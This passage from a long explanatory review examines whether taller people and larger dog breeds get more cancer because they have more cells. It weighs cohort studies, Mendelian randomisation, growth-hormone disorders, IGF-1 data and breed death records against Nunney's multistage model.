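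These tissues may not have more cells in taller people, but Nunney considers this unlikely. He suggests instead that other causes, such as smoking and infection, hide the effect. They could do so only if they were more common or more harmful among short people, because under the equation, a cause that raised the mutation rate equally in everyone would not change the ratio between tall and short people.

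In the Million Women Study, Green and colleagues found that the incidence of smoking-related cancers rose by 17% per 10 cm of height in women who had never smoked but by only 5% in current smokers. For other cancers, the increases were similar in smokers and non-smokers. Even for smoking-related cancers, an extra 10 cm meant about 30 more cases per 100,000 women a year in both groups, because the rate was 176 in women who had never smoked and 599 in smokers. Smoking seems to have added about the same number of cancers more or less regardless of height.

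This differs from the equation's prediction that smoking should multiply the risks of tall and short women by the same amount. One possible reason is that short smokers had smoked more, or for longer, than tall smokers. Green and colleagues adjusted only for whether a smoker smoked fewer than 15 cigarettes a day or at least 15, so differences within these groups could have reduced the apparent effect of height.

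Smoking habits may also explain why lung cancer risk in Sweden rose by 17% per 10 cm of height in women but only 4% in men. In the cohorts that Wirén and colleagues pooled, the shortest men were more likely to smoke than the tallest (35% compared with 30%), while the shortest women were less likely to smoke than the tallest (25% compared with 29%). If the people in the Swedish registers had similar habits, a study without smoking data would underestimate the effect of height on lung cancer in men and overestimate it in women.

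For stomach cancer, the most plausible explanation is infection with *Helicobacter pylori*, a stomach bacterium that is the most important risk factor for the disease. Infected children tend to grow poorly, so infected people are more likely to be short as well as to get stomach cancer. This could offset or even reverse the effect of cell number. Wirén and colleagues found that men's risk of stomach cancer fell by 8% for every 5 cm of height. In Korean data, however, the tallest fifth had 11% more stomach cancer than the shortest fifth, or about 7% more per 10 cm.

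The case for infection is weaker for cervical cancer. Human papillomavirus greatly increases the risk, but Nunney cites no evidence that short women are more likely to have it. He leaves open why a few cancers show no effect of height.

### What the increase means for one person

A 10% increase in the rate of cancer is a modest change in absolute terms. Suppose 40% of people of a certain height develop cancer during their lives, which is realistic for a rich country. If people 10 cm taller have a 10% higher rate at every age and live equally long, about 43% of them will develop it (not 44%, because some of the extra cancers occur in people who would have had cancer anyway).

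The difference over a single year is much smaller. The women in the Million Women Study had about 8.3 new cancers per 1,000 each year. An increase of 16% adds about 1.3, or one case a year for every 750 women. The average height of adults in Europe rose by about 1 cm per decade during the 20th century, and Green and colleagues estimate that this could have raised cancer incidence by 10 to 15%, if the added height did not change other risk factors.

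Wirén and colleagues cite a combined analysis of more than a million people in which taller people had lower mortality overall. They were more likely to die of cancer but less likely to die of cardiovascular disease. Because taller people live longer, they also have more years in which to develop cancer, so the difference in lifetime risk is slightly larger than the hazard ratio implies.

### Wealth, screening and childhood

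Adult wealth is unlikely to explain the link between height and cancer, even though taller people tend to be richer and cancer rates differ between rich and poor people. When Green and colleagues divided their participants into three groups by the wealth of the area where they lived, the effect of height was similar in all three. In Sweden, adjusting for education made little difference. Wirén and colleagues had no data on wealth, yet their results are close to those of the Million Women Study.

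Screening could also create a false link between height and cancer if taller people had more tests and so had more of their cancers found. Medical Xpress (2013) reports that the Women's Health Initiative results did not change when researchers adjusted for each woman's history of breast, cervical and colorectal screening. Taller people could still have more of the less formal checks, such as those that find melanomas and thyroid tumours.

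Such checks affect death rates less than diagnosis rates, and Wirén and colleagues found that height had a smaller effect on deaths. For every extra 10 cm of height, the risk of dying of cancer rose by about 6% in both sexes, while the risk of being diagnosed rose by 14% in women and 8% in men. Extra check-ups might explain part of the gap, and so might better treatment for richer patients, who are more often tall. The figures for deaths are also less precise.

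Childhood conditions are much harder to rule out. Most cohort studies recruit people in middle age and have little data on their childhood diet and illnesses. Wirén and colleagues looked separately at Norwegians and Austrians born before the end of 1945, some of whom may have gone hungry during the war, and found no clear difference in the effect of height. But the wartime shortage affected most children of that generation, so this result is weak evidence about differences between well-fed and poorly fed children in normal times.

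Geoffrey Kabat, who led both of the American analyses, told Medical Xpress that the link between height and cancer suggests a role for early-life exposures, including nutrition, whereas Nunney attributes it mainly to the number of cells. Adjusting for adult habits and income cannot show which explanation is right.

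## Is height itself the cause? Evidence from genes and growth hormones

A tall person may owe the extra height to genes, a good childhood diet or both. On the cell-number hypothesis, ten extra centimetres bring the same extra cells, and so the same extra cancer risk, whatever produced them. On the indirect-effect hypothesis, if good childhood nutrition raises both height and cancer risk, people who are tall because they ate well should get more cancer, but people who are tall because of their genes should not.

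In another version of the indirect-effect hypothesis, growth hormones cause the extra cancers. This version is harder to distinguish from an effect of cell number. Growth hormone, from the pituitary gland, acts mainly by making the body produce IGF-1. Blood levels of IGF-1 are highest during the growth spurt of puberty, according to *The role of growth hormone in metastasis and angiogenesis of breast cancer*. Some researchers think high levels early in life cause cancer later, and others blame lifelong exposure to IGF-1 and insulin. Because genes as well as diet affect IGF-1 levels, people with genes for tallness could get more cancer under this version too.

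The cell-number hypothesis predicts that cancer risk rises 11 to 13% per 10 cm of height. Nunney points out that most versions of the indirect-effect hypothesis predict no particular figure, so a rise of 5% or 30% would fit them equally well. The exception is the idea that taller people's cells divide faster, because the multistage model gives the difference in risk for any given difference in division rate.

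### How Mendelian randomisation works

Mendelian randomisation uses inherited gene variants to estimate the effect of a trait such as height. A parent carries two copies of most genes and passes on one of them at random. Two brothers can therefore differ by chance in how many height-raising variants they inherit, much as patients in a drug trial differ by chance in whether they receive the drug. Diet, illness and cancer cannot change which variants they inherited.

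Researchers identify the variants by comparing the DNA and heights of hundreds of thousands of people. They then estimate how much more often cancer occurs in people who carry each variant, usually from a different set of data. They divide a variant's effect on cancer by its effect on height to estimate how height affects cancer risk. Suppose a variant adds 0.2 cm to height and raises the odds of cancer by 0.2%. Ten centimetres is 50 times as much height, so the odds would be multiplied by 1.002 to the power 50, a rise of about 10%. The estimate from a single variant is very imprecise, so researchers average the estimates from hundreds of variants, giving more weight to the more precise ones.

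The method depends on three assumptions. The variants must affect height, which is easy to check. They must be unrelated to other causes of cancer, such as poverty or smoking. And they must affect cancer only through height. A variant that made people taller and separately weakened their DNA repair, a double effect geneticists call pleiotropy, would break the third assumption, because the estimated effect of height on cancer would wrongly include the effect of weaker DNA repair.

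### Genetic estimates for height and cancer

Khankari, Shu and colleagues (2016), in *Association between Adult Height and Risk of Colorectal, Lung, and Prostate Cancer*, used up to 423 genetic variants, which together explain about 16% of the variation in height. They compared their results with pooled results from cohort studies.

| Cancer | Rise per 10 cm, from genes | 95% confidence interval | Rise per 10 cm, from cohorts |
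|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 19% | 7 to 33% | 17% |
| Colorectal | 58% | 14 to 118% | 12% |
| Lung | 10% | 0 to 22% | 6% |
| Prostate | 3% | −8 to 15% | 7% |

The two methods agree well for breast and lung cancer. The genetic figure for colorectal cancer is much higher than the cohort figure, but it comes from only 5,100 cases. Khankari and colleagues attribute the gap to chance and cite a genetic study with twice as many cases that found a rise of 7%. For prostate cancer, the genetic estimate is consistent with both no effect and the cohort result.

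Ong, An and colleagues (2018), in *Height and overall cancer risk and mortality*, applied the method to all cancers except the common non-melanoma skin cancers. They used 2,059 genetic variants to compare 46,155 people with cancer and 264,638 people without it in UK Biobank. Their results correspond to a rise in cancer risk of about 11% per 10 cm of height, or 15% in women and 6% in men. Nunney's prediction for women (13%) fits these results well, but his prediction for men (11%) is at the very top of the confidence interval. Prostate cancer may explain some of the shortfall in men, since it is common and they found that height had no effect on it. Height also raised the risk of dying of cancer by about 9% per 10 cm, which makes it less likely that taller people are diagnosed with more cancer only because more of their harmless tumours are found.

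*Body size and composition and risk of site-specific cancers* (Vithayathil, Carter and colleagues, 2021) also used UK Biobank, so its result is not independent, but it used 293 variants chosen from earlier research and included more cancer cases (59,647). It reported a 9% rise in risk per 6.5 cm of height, which is about 14% per 10 cm. The same conversion gives rises of 14% for colorectal cancer, 19% for breast cancer and 31% for kidney cancer. Ovarian cancer is a possible exception to the cell-number prediction. In international data on 25,509 cases, its risk rose by about 62% per 10 cm, and even the lower confidence limit of 22% exceeds the 20% predicted for an organ with a b of 3.

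Smaller pieces of evidence support the same conclusion. *Genetically determined height was associated with lung cancer risk* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2018) found the link among East Asians by comparing 7,127 patients with 6,818 controls. *Height, autoimmune thyroid disease and thyroid cancer* reports a link for thyroid cancer, which suggests that extra check-ups among tall people don't fully explain the high figures in Korea. For colorectal cancer at unusually young ages, *Genome-wide association studies and Mendelian randomization analyses provide insights into the causes* reports a 9% rise in risk per 9.2 cm of height. That is close to the figures for colorectal cancer in general, as expected if height has the same effect at every age.

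The newest large analysis may be consistent with the earlier findings, although its result for colorectal cancer looks weaker. In *Insights from the largest diverse ancestry sex-specific disease map*, Papadopoulou, Litkowski and colleagues (2025) scored up to 840,000 people on 6,797 height variants and looked for links with 1,768 diseases and other conditions. They confirmed the link with breast cancer, but colorectal cancer rose by only 2% for each standard deviation of the score, which was not significant after they corrected for testing so many conditions. However, a standard deviation of the score corresponds to fewer centimetres than a standard deviation of height, because the score captures only part of the variation in height. If it corresponded to 3 cm, a 2% rise would be about 7% per 10 cm, the same as in the larger study that Khankari and colleagues cite.

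### Childhood conditions

Genes for tallness raise cancer risk by about as much per centimetre as height does in cohort studies. This is hard to explain by childhood conditions alone. If good nutrition or freedom from infection caused the extra cancer, and height were only a sign of a good childhood, these genes should have little or no effect on cancer risk.

Height variants are distributed most randomly between siblings, but these studies mostly compared unrelated people. Tall parents tend to be richer, so a child who inherits their height variants may also grow up in a richer home. People also tend to marry partners of similar height, which can tie height variants to other inherited traits. Papadopoulou and colleagues note that variants have smaller effects on height when researchers compare siblings than when they compare unrelated people, so such family effects are real. Nobody seems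 to have repeated the cancer analyses within families on a large enough scale to measure how much these effects change the results. However, when Ong and colleagues dropped every variant associated with smoking, weight, alcohol, or coffee and tea drinking, the rise per 10 cm fell only slightly, from about 11% to 9%.

Testicular cancer provides the best evidence that childhood growth itself affects cancer risk. *Postnatal determinants of testicular germ cell tumor by histological subtypes* compared men with and without the disease. Men who grew taller than expected from their parents' heights had a considerably higher risk, but men with tall parents did not. If the cell-number hypothesis is right, both groups should have more cancer, because tall parents tend to have tall sons. However, parents' heights predict their son's height only roughly, so the expected effect of parental height is small,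 and a study of a rare cancer could easily miss it. The strong effect of exceeding the expected height still suggests that, for this cancer, something in childhood or adolescence matters beyond the number of cells.

### Why genes cannot separate cell number from hormones

Genetic studies provide much weaker evidence against the hormonal explanation. Some height variants lie in genes of the IGF-1 pathway, and Khankari and colleagues note that this pathway both speeds up cell division and inhibits apoptosis. A person who inherits such a variant may have more cells, faster-dividing cells and damaged cells that survive longer, but a Mendelian randomisation study would count all the resulting cancer as an effect of height.

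Researchers commonly check for pleiotropy with a test called Egger regression, in which they plot each variant's effect on cancer against its effect on height. If the variants affect cancer only through height, the line through the points should pass through zero, since a variant that doesn't change height should not change cancer risk. Khankari and colleagues and Ong and colleagues both found lines that passed close enough to zero to pass this test. But suppose that every variant raised height by raising IGF-1, and that IGF-1 then caused the cancer. The line would still pass through zero, because variants with larger effects on height would have proportionally larger effects on cancer. The test therefore cannot rule out the hormonal explanation.

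Searches for cancer genes have found height variants linked to breast, prostate, colorectal and testicular cancer. Nunney warns that if taller people get more cancer because they have more cells, these variants raise risk only by making people bigger, and studying them would explain little about how those cancers start.

### Laron syndrome

People with Laron syndrome inherit two faulty copies of the gene for the growth hormone receptor, so they make very little IGF-1. Nunney gives their average adult height as about 118 cm for women and 124 cm for men. If cell number rises with the square of height, a 118 cm woman should have (118/162)², or about 53%, of the cancer risk of a woman of average height. For a 124 cm man, the figure is (124/175)², or about 50%.

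The actual reduction appears to be larger. Jaime Guevara-Aguirre and colleagues (2011), in *Growth hormone receptor deficiency is associated with a major reduction*, followed 99 people with the syndrome in Ecuador for 22 years. They also surveyed families about affected people who had died earlier. They found one case of cancer, which the patient survived, compared with a prevalence of 17% among unaffected relatives. *Congenital IGF-I deficiency tends to confer protection against postnatal development of malignancies* (Orit Steuerman and colleagues, 2011) drew on a worldwide survey of patients with several inherited hormone deficiencies. None of the 230 patients with Laron syndrome had developed cancer. There were 30 cases among 752 parents and siblings of the patients in the survey.

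Relatives make good controls in some ways, because they share many of the patients' other genes, often live in the same places and eat similar food. But most of the relatives in the worldwide survey were parents, who are a generation older than the patients, and cancer risk rises steeply with age. Parents also carry one faulty copy of the gene. If a single copy gives slight protection, comparing patients with their parents understates the benefit of having two.

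The numbers are also small. Thirty cases among 752 relatives is 4%, and at that rate 230 people would have about nine cancers. At half that rate they would have four or five, and the chance of seeing none would be about 1%. But if the patients were young enough that half the usual risk meant only two cancers, the chance of seeing none would be about one in seven. The survey is therefore convincing evidence that people with Laron syndrome get little cancer, but weaker evidence that they get less than half the usual amount. The Ecuadorian results strengthen the case, although they have the same problem of age.

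Nunney suggests that slower cell division accounts for the additional protection. If people with Laron syndrome had a tenth of the usual risk, and their cancers needed six driver mutations, their cells would have to divide about 24% more slowly, as well as being fewer. Low IGF-1 might also lower the mutation rate and strengthen apoptosis, the process by which damaged cells destroy themselves. Guevara-Aguirre and colleagues grew human breast cells in blood serum from patients and exposed them to hydrogen peroxide, which damages DNA. The cells had fewer DNA breaks than cells grown in relatives' serum, and more of them destroyed themselves.

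The predicted half is uncertain, because Nunney estimated how cell number changes with height from people of ordinary size. A body that has grown without normal hormone signals may have different proportions. If cell number rose with the cube of height in these patients, cell number alone would lower a woman's risk to 39% of normal. Laron syndrome is good evidence that growth hormones affect cancer, but it is an extreme case, so we can learn little from it about how much hormones contribute to the difference in cancer risk between a woman of 160 cm and one of 170 cm.

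### Acromegaly

Acromegaly is roughly the opposite condition. A benign tumour of the pituitary gland releases too much growth hormone, which raises IGF-1 well above normal. It usually begins in adulthood, when the bones can no longer lengthen, so patients do not become much taller, although their hands, feet and internal organs grow. Researchers can therefore use it to study the hormones' effects with little change in height.

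*Cancer Incidence in Patients With Acromegaly* (Jakob Dal and colleagues, 2018) compared 529 Danish patients with the general population. The patients had 10% more cancer, a difference that could be due to chance. When Dal and colleagues pooled 23 studies, including their own, they found 50% more cancer, with 2.6 times the usual rate of colorectal cancer and about nine times the usual rate of thyroid cancer. The pooled figures are probably too high, because small and single-hospital studies reported the largest excesses, and doctors examine these patients' bowels and thyroids more often than other people's.

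Even if the 50% figure is right, it is a modest rise for such a large excess of hormone. In the multistage model, cells dividing 7% faster throughout life would produce that rise in a cancer that needs six mutations. Patients have the excess for only part of their lives, so their cells would have to divide more than 7% faster while they are ill. Their enlarged organs may also contain more cells, so acromegaly does not completely separate the effect of faster division from the effect of having more cells.

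### IGF-1 in the general population

Among people without either disorder, those with more IGF-1 get slightly more of some cancers. *Insulin‐like growth factor‐1 and site‐specific cancers* used Mendelian randomisation to study IGF-1 and found some evidence that it raises the risk of colorectal cancer, but inconsistent results for breast and prostate cancer. It also cites an earlier study in which colorectal cancer rose by 8% for each standard deviation of genetically predicted IGF-1. In that study, cancer was also more common in each part of the large bowel among people with more IGF-1 in their blood.

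Nunney cites some direct evidence for faster cell division too. In one study, people with more IGF-1 had faster-dividing cells in the lining of the colon, and laboratory studies found the same link in two types of skin cell.

However, tall adults have only slightly more IGF-1 than short ones. In UK Biobank, the correlation between height and blood IGF-1 was about 0.11 in women and 0.12 in men, according to *Does insulin-like growth factor moderate the association between height and risk*. At that correlation, a person 10 cm taller than another of the same sex (about 1.5 standard deviations) has on average only about 0.17 standard deviations more IGF-1. If a full standard deviation of IGF-1 raises the risk of colorectal cancer by 8%, this extra IGF-1 raises it by a little over 1%, whereas cohort studies show a 12% rise for 10 cm of height. Adult levels of IGF-1 therefore seem able to explain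 only about a tenth of the effect of height on this cancer. The true share could be somewhat higher, because one blood sample in middle age is an imperfect guide to lifelong levels. The calculation also leaves out any lasting effect of high IGF-1 at puberty.

The UK Biobank researchers also tested whether height had a larger effect on cancer in people with high IGF-1, and found no difference. This is weaker evidence against the hormone than it seems, because the multistage model predicts the same result even if some of height's effect comes from IGF-1. In that model, cell number and division rate each multiply the risk, so a given increase in height should have the same proportional effect at every level of IGF-1. To find out how much of height's effect comes from IGF-1, researchers need to include both factors in one analysis and see how far the effect of height shrinks.

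Went, Sud and colleagues (2024), in *Phenome-wide Mendelian randomisation analysis of 378,142 cases reveals risk factors*, used genetic data to separate the effects of height and IGF-1. In effect, they compared people with the same genetic tendency to high IGF-1 but different tendencies to tallness, and the reverse. For colorectal cancer, height still had a significant effect after they allowed for IGF-1, but IGF-1 no longer had one after they allowed for height, which fits the cell-number hypothesis. For breast cancer, IGF-1 still had a significant effect after they allowed for height. Both of these remaining effects only just reached significance (p-values of 0.045 and 0.049), so a somewhat different choice of variants or cases might have changed either result.

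### Obesity and height

Nunney offers another argument against the hormonal explanation. Some researchers hold that lifelong exposure to insulin and IGF-1 explains why both obese people and tall people get more cancer. If so, the cancers that rise most with obesity should also rise most with height. Nunney compared the two effects across 18 cancers in women and 16 in men. The correlation was −0.02 in women and 0.33 in men, and neither differed significantly from zero.

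This test could miss a real relationship because it compares so few cancers. With 16 cancers, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be significant, so the men's result is consistent with anything from a slight negative correlation to a strong positive one. Random error in the estimates for each cancer also pulls the correlation towards zero. Obesity affects cancer in other ways too, notably through sex hormones and inflammation, and these could hide a shared effect of IGF-1. The argument is evidence against insulin and IGF-1 being the main cause of both links, but not against IGF-1 playing a smaller role in the effect of height.

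Genetic studies support the view that height and obesity affect cancer risk differently. Vithayathil and colleagues found that genes for a higher body mass index raised the risk of cancers of the stomach, liver, pancreas and womb but lowered the risk of prostate cancer and, in the international data, breast cancer. Genes for height raised the risk of cancers both inside and outside the digestive system. Having more cells should raise the risk across many tissues in this way.

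### How much cell number explains

Taller people probably get more cancer mainly because they have more cells. The difference in cell number predicts roughly the right increase without any adjustment to fit the cancer data, and genes for tallness produce about the same increase as height does in cohort studies. Neither childhood conditions nor adult IGF-1 seems to account for most of the increase. The evidence is still indirect, because nobody has counted the stem cells of tall and short people or compared how fast those cells divide.

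Faster cell division probably contributes, but for most cancers, extra cells already explain most of the increase in risk with height. If extra cells raise risk by 12% per 10 cm and the true total is 15%, near the top of the range in most studies, division would need to be only about 0.5% faster to account for the rest in a cancer that needs six mutations. Faster division has more to explain in melanoma, where risk rises much more with height than the number of cells predicts. It could also matter more in general if the number of cells at risk rises less steeply with height than body mass does. The balance between the two causes matters in practice because, as Nunney points out, adults cannot change the number of cells in their bodies, but doctors might be able to lower unusually high IGF-1.

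## Death and illness records of dog breeds

Human height provides only a weak test of the cell-number hypothesis, because lean mass rarely varies more than twofold among adults of the same sex. A bias from smoking or income could be as large as the 11 to 13% increase in cancer risk that the hypothesis predicts for 10 cm of height. Dogs vary far more in size. Nunney, whose 2024 study fitted the multistage model to cancer deaths in dog breeds, notes that a 77 kg mastiff weighs over 35 times as much as a 2.1 kg Chihuahua. The hypothesis predicts that a 35 kg breed has about seven times the cancer risk of a 5 kg breed at the same age, and differences in diet or care are unlikely to produce a gap that large.

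Dog breeds differ in many genes besides those for size, which makes the effect of size harder to isolate. Few countries register cancers in dogs as thoroughly as cancers in people, so most comparisons between breeds rely on the share of each breed's deaths caused by cancer.

### Three sets of death records

Nunney's American figures come from *Mortality in North American dogs from 1984 to 2004* (Fleming, Creevy and Promislow, 2011), which used veterinary hospital records of 74,556 deaths. In the 81 breeds Nunney used, the share of deaths from cancer ranged from 4% in miniature pinschers to 55% in Bernese mountain dogs. The records came from 27 teaching hospitals, according to Whole Dog Journal's *A Study of Breed-Related Causes of Death in Dogs*, and may over-represent severe and unusual illnesses. Nunney excluded accidental deaths because they made up more than a tenth of the total and were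 mostly of young dogs.

The British figures come from owners. For *Methods and mortality results of a health survey of purebred dogs* (2010), Adams, Evans and colleagues sent about 58,000 questionnaires to breed club members, asking about dogs that had died in the previous ten years. Owners returned 24% of the questionnaires, with details of 15,881 deaths, and attributed 27% of these deaths to cancer. The response rate ranged from under 5% to 65% across breeds, and Adams and colleagues warn that many of the breeds may not represent British pedigree dogs in general. Nunney used 68 breeds, some with very few deaths, such as the Brittany with 28.

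The third source is the public database of the Finnish Kennel Club, where owners record when and why their dogs died. *How Size and Genetic Diversity Shape Lifespan Across Breeds*, by Kraus and her colleagues, covers more than 40,000 of these dogs and gave Nunney figures for 119 breeds. A database like this can make dogs seem shorter-lived than they are. By 2020, for instance, the only recorded deaths among dogs born in 2015 were of those that died young. Kraus and her colleagues corrected for this by estimating lifespans only from dogs born between 1988 and 2002, nearly all of which had died. Without the correction, they would have underestimated some breeds' lifespans by up to three years.

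Owners' reports of causes of death are unreliable. In the British survey, they attributed 18% of deaths to "old age". *Longevity and mortality in Kennel Club registered dog breeds in the UK* reports that old age was also the most common specific cause in a later British survey, ahead of unspecified cancer. Some of these dogs probably had tumours that nobody found. Kraus reports that old age accounts for a larger share of deaths in small breeds than in large ones. If some of these deaths were due to cancer, the records understate cancer most in small breeds and so exaggerate the effect of size.

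The three sources nevertheless agree fairly well about which breeds die of cancer most often. Across the 36 breeds that appear in all of them, the correlation in the share of deaths due to cancer was 0.74 between the American and British records and between the British and Finnish records, and 0.59 between the American and Finnish records. Random errors would not produce such agreement, so breeds must really differ in how often they die of cancer.

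### A curve that rises and then falls

To apply the multistage model to breeds, Nunney assumed that the number of cells at risk is proportional to a breed's weight, W, in kilograms. He combined the mutation rate, the division rate and the number of cells per kilogram into a single constant, A. The predicted share of deaths from cancer is then:

p = A·W·T^M

As before, T is lifespan in years and M is the number of driver mutations that a cancer needs. Larger breeds live shorter lives, and Nunney estimated each breed's lifespan from its weight:

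T = 13.3 − 0.08W

This formula combines two earlier ones, from British and American data, that have the same slope but intercepts 1.4 years apart. Each additional kilogram shortens life by 0.08 years, or 29 days. The corrected Finnish records give a similar loss of 26 days per kilogram.

Nunney estimated each breed's lifespan from its weight because cancer shortens life. If the equation used actual lifespans, a breed with an unusual amount of cancer would have a low T, and the equation would predict less cancer for it than for a healthy breed of the same weight.

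He then tried values of M from 2 to 6, separately and in combination, and found that 4 fitted best overall. For the 85 breeds that appear in at least two of the three sources, the best value of A was 7.84 × 10⁻⁷. A 35 kg breed has an expected lifespan of 13.3 − 2.8, or 10.5 years. Raising 10.5 to the fourth power gives about 12,155, and multiplying that by 35 and by A gives 0.33, so cancer should cause about a third of the breed's deaths. The table gives the same calculation for other weights, and its last column shows what the equation would predict if all breeds lived 10.5 years.

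| Breed weight | Expected lifespan | Predicted cancer share | Share with a lifespan of 10.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kg | 13.1 years | 5% | 2% |
| 10 kg | 12.5 years | 19% | 10% |
| 20 kg | 11.7 years | 29% | 19% |
| 35 kg | 10.5 years | 33% | 33% |
| 50 kg | 9.3 years | 29% | 48% |
| 70 kg | 7.7 years | 19% | 67% |

A 70 kg breed has twice as many cells as a 35 kg breed, which doubles the risk at any given age. But its lifespan is 27% shorter, and because the equation raises lifespan to the fourth power, this reduces the risk by 71%. The combined effect is to lower the cancer share from 33% to 19%, the same as for a 10 kg breed. (The highest figures in the last column are too high, because the equation assumes that each cancer is rare.)

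The predicted share peaks at 13.3/(5 × 0.08), or about 33 kg. At that weight, an extra kilogram adds 3% more cells but also shortens life by about 0.75%, which lowers the risk by 3%, so the effects cancel out. The effect of the extra cells is larger than that of the shorter life in lighter breeds and smaller in heavier ones.

Among the 85 breeds in the records, the Chihuahua, Pomeranian and Pekinese had the lowest cancer shares, at 10% or less. Six of the nine breeds with the highest shares weighed between 29 and 42 kg, while the three breeds above 60 kg had lower shares.

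### How well the curve fits

The estimate of four for M is fairly stable. Four fitted the American and British records best. Five fitted the Finnish records slightly better, and three fitted the 36 breeds common to all three sources slightly better, but neither advantage was large enough to count as a real difference. Two and six fitted clearly worse in every case. Treating closely related breeds as separate data points could have distorted the result by counting the same ancestry many times, so Nunney repeated the analysis with averages for 16 groups of related breeds. The best value of M was again four, and A changed by only 4%.

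Four is also a plausible number of driver mutations for cancer in dogs. Tumour sequencing suggests that human cancers need about five on average. Wolves, the ancestors of dogs, are about half as heavy as people and have about a fifth of the reproductive lifespan. If natural selection has left both species with the same cancer risk during their breeding years, and people need five mutations where wolves need four, the equation gives a rate of 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ a year for cells to acquire each mutation. With a mutation rate of one in a million per division, stem cells would have to divide about every 23 days, which is realistic for many human tissues. Nunney calls this argument "hand waving", and it shows only that four is not an absurd result.

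For a 35 kg breed, the fitted share of deaths from cancer is 38% in the American data, 35% in the British and 27% in the Finnish. Large dogs in Finland may get less cancer, but the difference more probably reflects how hospitals and owners record causes of death. The shape of the fitted curve is therefore better evidence than the percentages.

Even with this shape, weight explains only 19 to 43% of the variation between breeds, as the correlation between the fitted and recorded shares ranged from 0.43 in the British data to 0.66 in the American data. Some of the remaining variation is due to chance, because the samples can be small. If cancer caused 30% of deaths in a breed, the share in a sample of 28 deaths could easily be anywhere from 13 to 47%.

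The agreement between the three sources suggests that chance is not the whole explanation. If the sources are independent, correlations of 0.59 to 0.74 between them mean that roughly 59% to 74% of the variation in each reflects lasting differences between breeds. Weight therefore seems to explain between a quarter and two-thirds of these differences, depending on the source. The rest must come from something else about the breeds or from errors the sources share.

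One such error is in the lifespans, because weight is only a rough guide to how long a breed lives. *Giant dog breeds under primary veterinary care in the UK* reports that giant breeds died at a median age of 8.9 years, which is what the formula gives for a 55 kg breed. But the median was 7.7 years for Bernese mountain dogs and 11.2 for Alaskan malamutes. Face shape also matters. Smithsonian Magazine reports a median lifespan of 9.8 years for French bulldogs, which are medium-sized and flat-nosed, but the formula gives that lifespan to a 44 kg breed.

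Because the equation uses the fourth power of lifespan, errors in lifespan have large effects on the prediction. If a 35 kg breed lived 9.5 years instead of 10.5, its predicted cancer share would be 22% instead of 33%. An overestimated lifespan may be why the bulldog, another flat-faced breed, had consistently less cancer than the curve predicts.

Deaths from other causes may also distort the comparison, because they vary with size. In a survey of living American dogs, owners reported a history of heart disease in 11% of dogs under 10 kg but 2% of those of 40 kg or more, so deaths from heart disease may lower the cancer share of small breeds. Fleming and colleagues found that larger breeds died more often of digestive and musculoskeletal problems, which would lower the cancer share of large breeds.

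Estimating lifespan from weight also limits what the fit can prove. In the fitted equation, only weight varies between breeds, so the result is a curve that rises with weight, peaks and falls. Nunney compared versions of the multistage model with one another, but not with other curves of this shape. His results show that the model can explain the pattern with a reasonable number of mutations, but data on dogs of known age are needed to show that short lives are the reason giant breeds have a low cancer share.

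### Cancer in large and small dogs of the same age

The survey that recorded heart disease is part of the Dog Aging Project, which follows the health of pet dogs across the United States. *Dog size and patterns of disease history across the canine age spectrum* (Nam, White and colleagues, 2024) analysed answers from 27,541 owners, about half of whom had mixed-breed dogs. Owners reported their dog's age and weight, and whether it had ever been diagnosed with cancer or a tumour. Overall, 6% of the dogs had. The proportion rose from 4% for dogs under 10 kg to 8% for dogs of 30 to 40 kg, then fell to 7% for heavier dogs, much like the cancer share in the death records.

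Nam and colleagues found that among dogs of the same age, the proportion with a history of cancer rose by 40% for each additional 13 kg of weight. Adjusting for sex, region and whether the dog was a purebred made little difference. The proportion also rose about 2.6-fold for every four years of age.

A third of the tumours in the same survey may have been harmless. In *Lifetime Prevalence of Tumors in Companion Dogs* (2022), a conference abstract that was not peer reviewed, Ruple, Schwartz and colleagues sorted them into 819 malignant and 404 benign. After they adjusted for age, the proportion of dogs with a malignant tumour still increased with size.

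This is good evidence that large dogs have more cancer at a given age, but the increase is smaller than expected from their number of cells. At 40% per 13 kg, a 45 kg dog would be about 2.8 times as likely to have had cancer as a 5 kg dog of the same age, but it should have about nine times as many cells. The survey probably underestimates the effect because it includes only living dogs, so it misses many that had cancers that kill quickly, such as bone cancer in large breeds. Some heavy dogs are also overweight and have fewer cells than lean dogs of the same weight.

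The effect of size also grew with age, by about 7% for every four years, although the equation predicts the same ratio at every age. One possible reason is that large dogs age faster than small ones. Kraus found that even among dogs said to have died of old age, those from large breeds died younger.

Among elderly dogs, cancer also caused a larger share of deaths in larger dogs. *Morbidity and mortality in elderly dogs* reports that cancer killed 45 of 81 dogs over 20 kg (56%) and 42 of 109 dogs of 20 kg or less (39%). Because all of these dogs were old, early deaths from other causes cannot have hidden much of the effect of size.

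Some giant breeds also have high death rates from cancer. *Breed-Predispositions to Cancer in Pedigree Dogs* (Dobson, 2013) cites Swedish insurance records in which the Irish wolfhound and the Saint Bernard were among the five breeds most likely to die of tumours. But Nunney found that the share of Irish wolfhound deaths caused by cancer was close to the curve in both the American and Finnish records. These findings are compatible if the breed has high death rates from both cancer and other causes.

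Large breeds also tend to get cancer younger, as Scientific American's *Size, Sex and Breed May Predict Dogs' Cancer Diagnosis* reports from a study of more than 3,000 dogs. The multistage model predicts this. If cancer requires four driver mutations, a dog with seven times as many cells as a smaller dog has the same total risk by age 8 as the smaller dog has by age 13. However, few large dogs live to 13, so their average age at diagnosis would be lower even if size had no effect on cancer.

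### Breeds with more cancer than their size predicts

Only four of the 85 breeds had cancer shares above the range in which 95% of breeds should fall: the flat-coated retriever, the Bernese mountain dog, the Scottish terrier and the bullmastiff. About two breeds would be expected above this range by chance alone. In Nunney's stricter test for outliers, only the flat-coated retriever had significantly more cancer than expected.

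The evidence for the Bernese mountain dog is stronger than this test suggests, because its cancer share was high in all three sources. The American figure of 55% is well above what the curve predicts for any weight. The breed also ranked first for deaths from tumours in the Swedish insurance records. *Lifespan of companion dogs seen in three independent primary care veterinary clinics*, a study of American dogs, found that the Bernese's group of mountain breeds has an unusually short lifespan even for its weight. Cancer is probably part of the reason in the Bernese.

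Vets attributed 28% of bullmastiff deaths in Australian veterinary records to mass lesions, according to *The Demography, Longevity and Mortality of Bullmastiffs Attending Veterinary Practices in Australia*. This is close to what the curve predicts for a breed weighing about 50 kg. The comparison is rough, because not every mass is a cancer and 17% of the dogs had no clear cause of death.

Apparent outliers from a single source are even less reliable. The Irish water spaniel had the highest cancer share of any breed in the British survey, but neither of the other sources included it. The Cairn terrier stood out in the American records and the Staffordshire bull terrier in the British ones, but both moved closer to the curve when Nunney added data from other countries.

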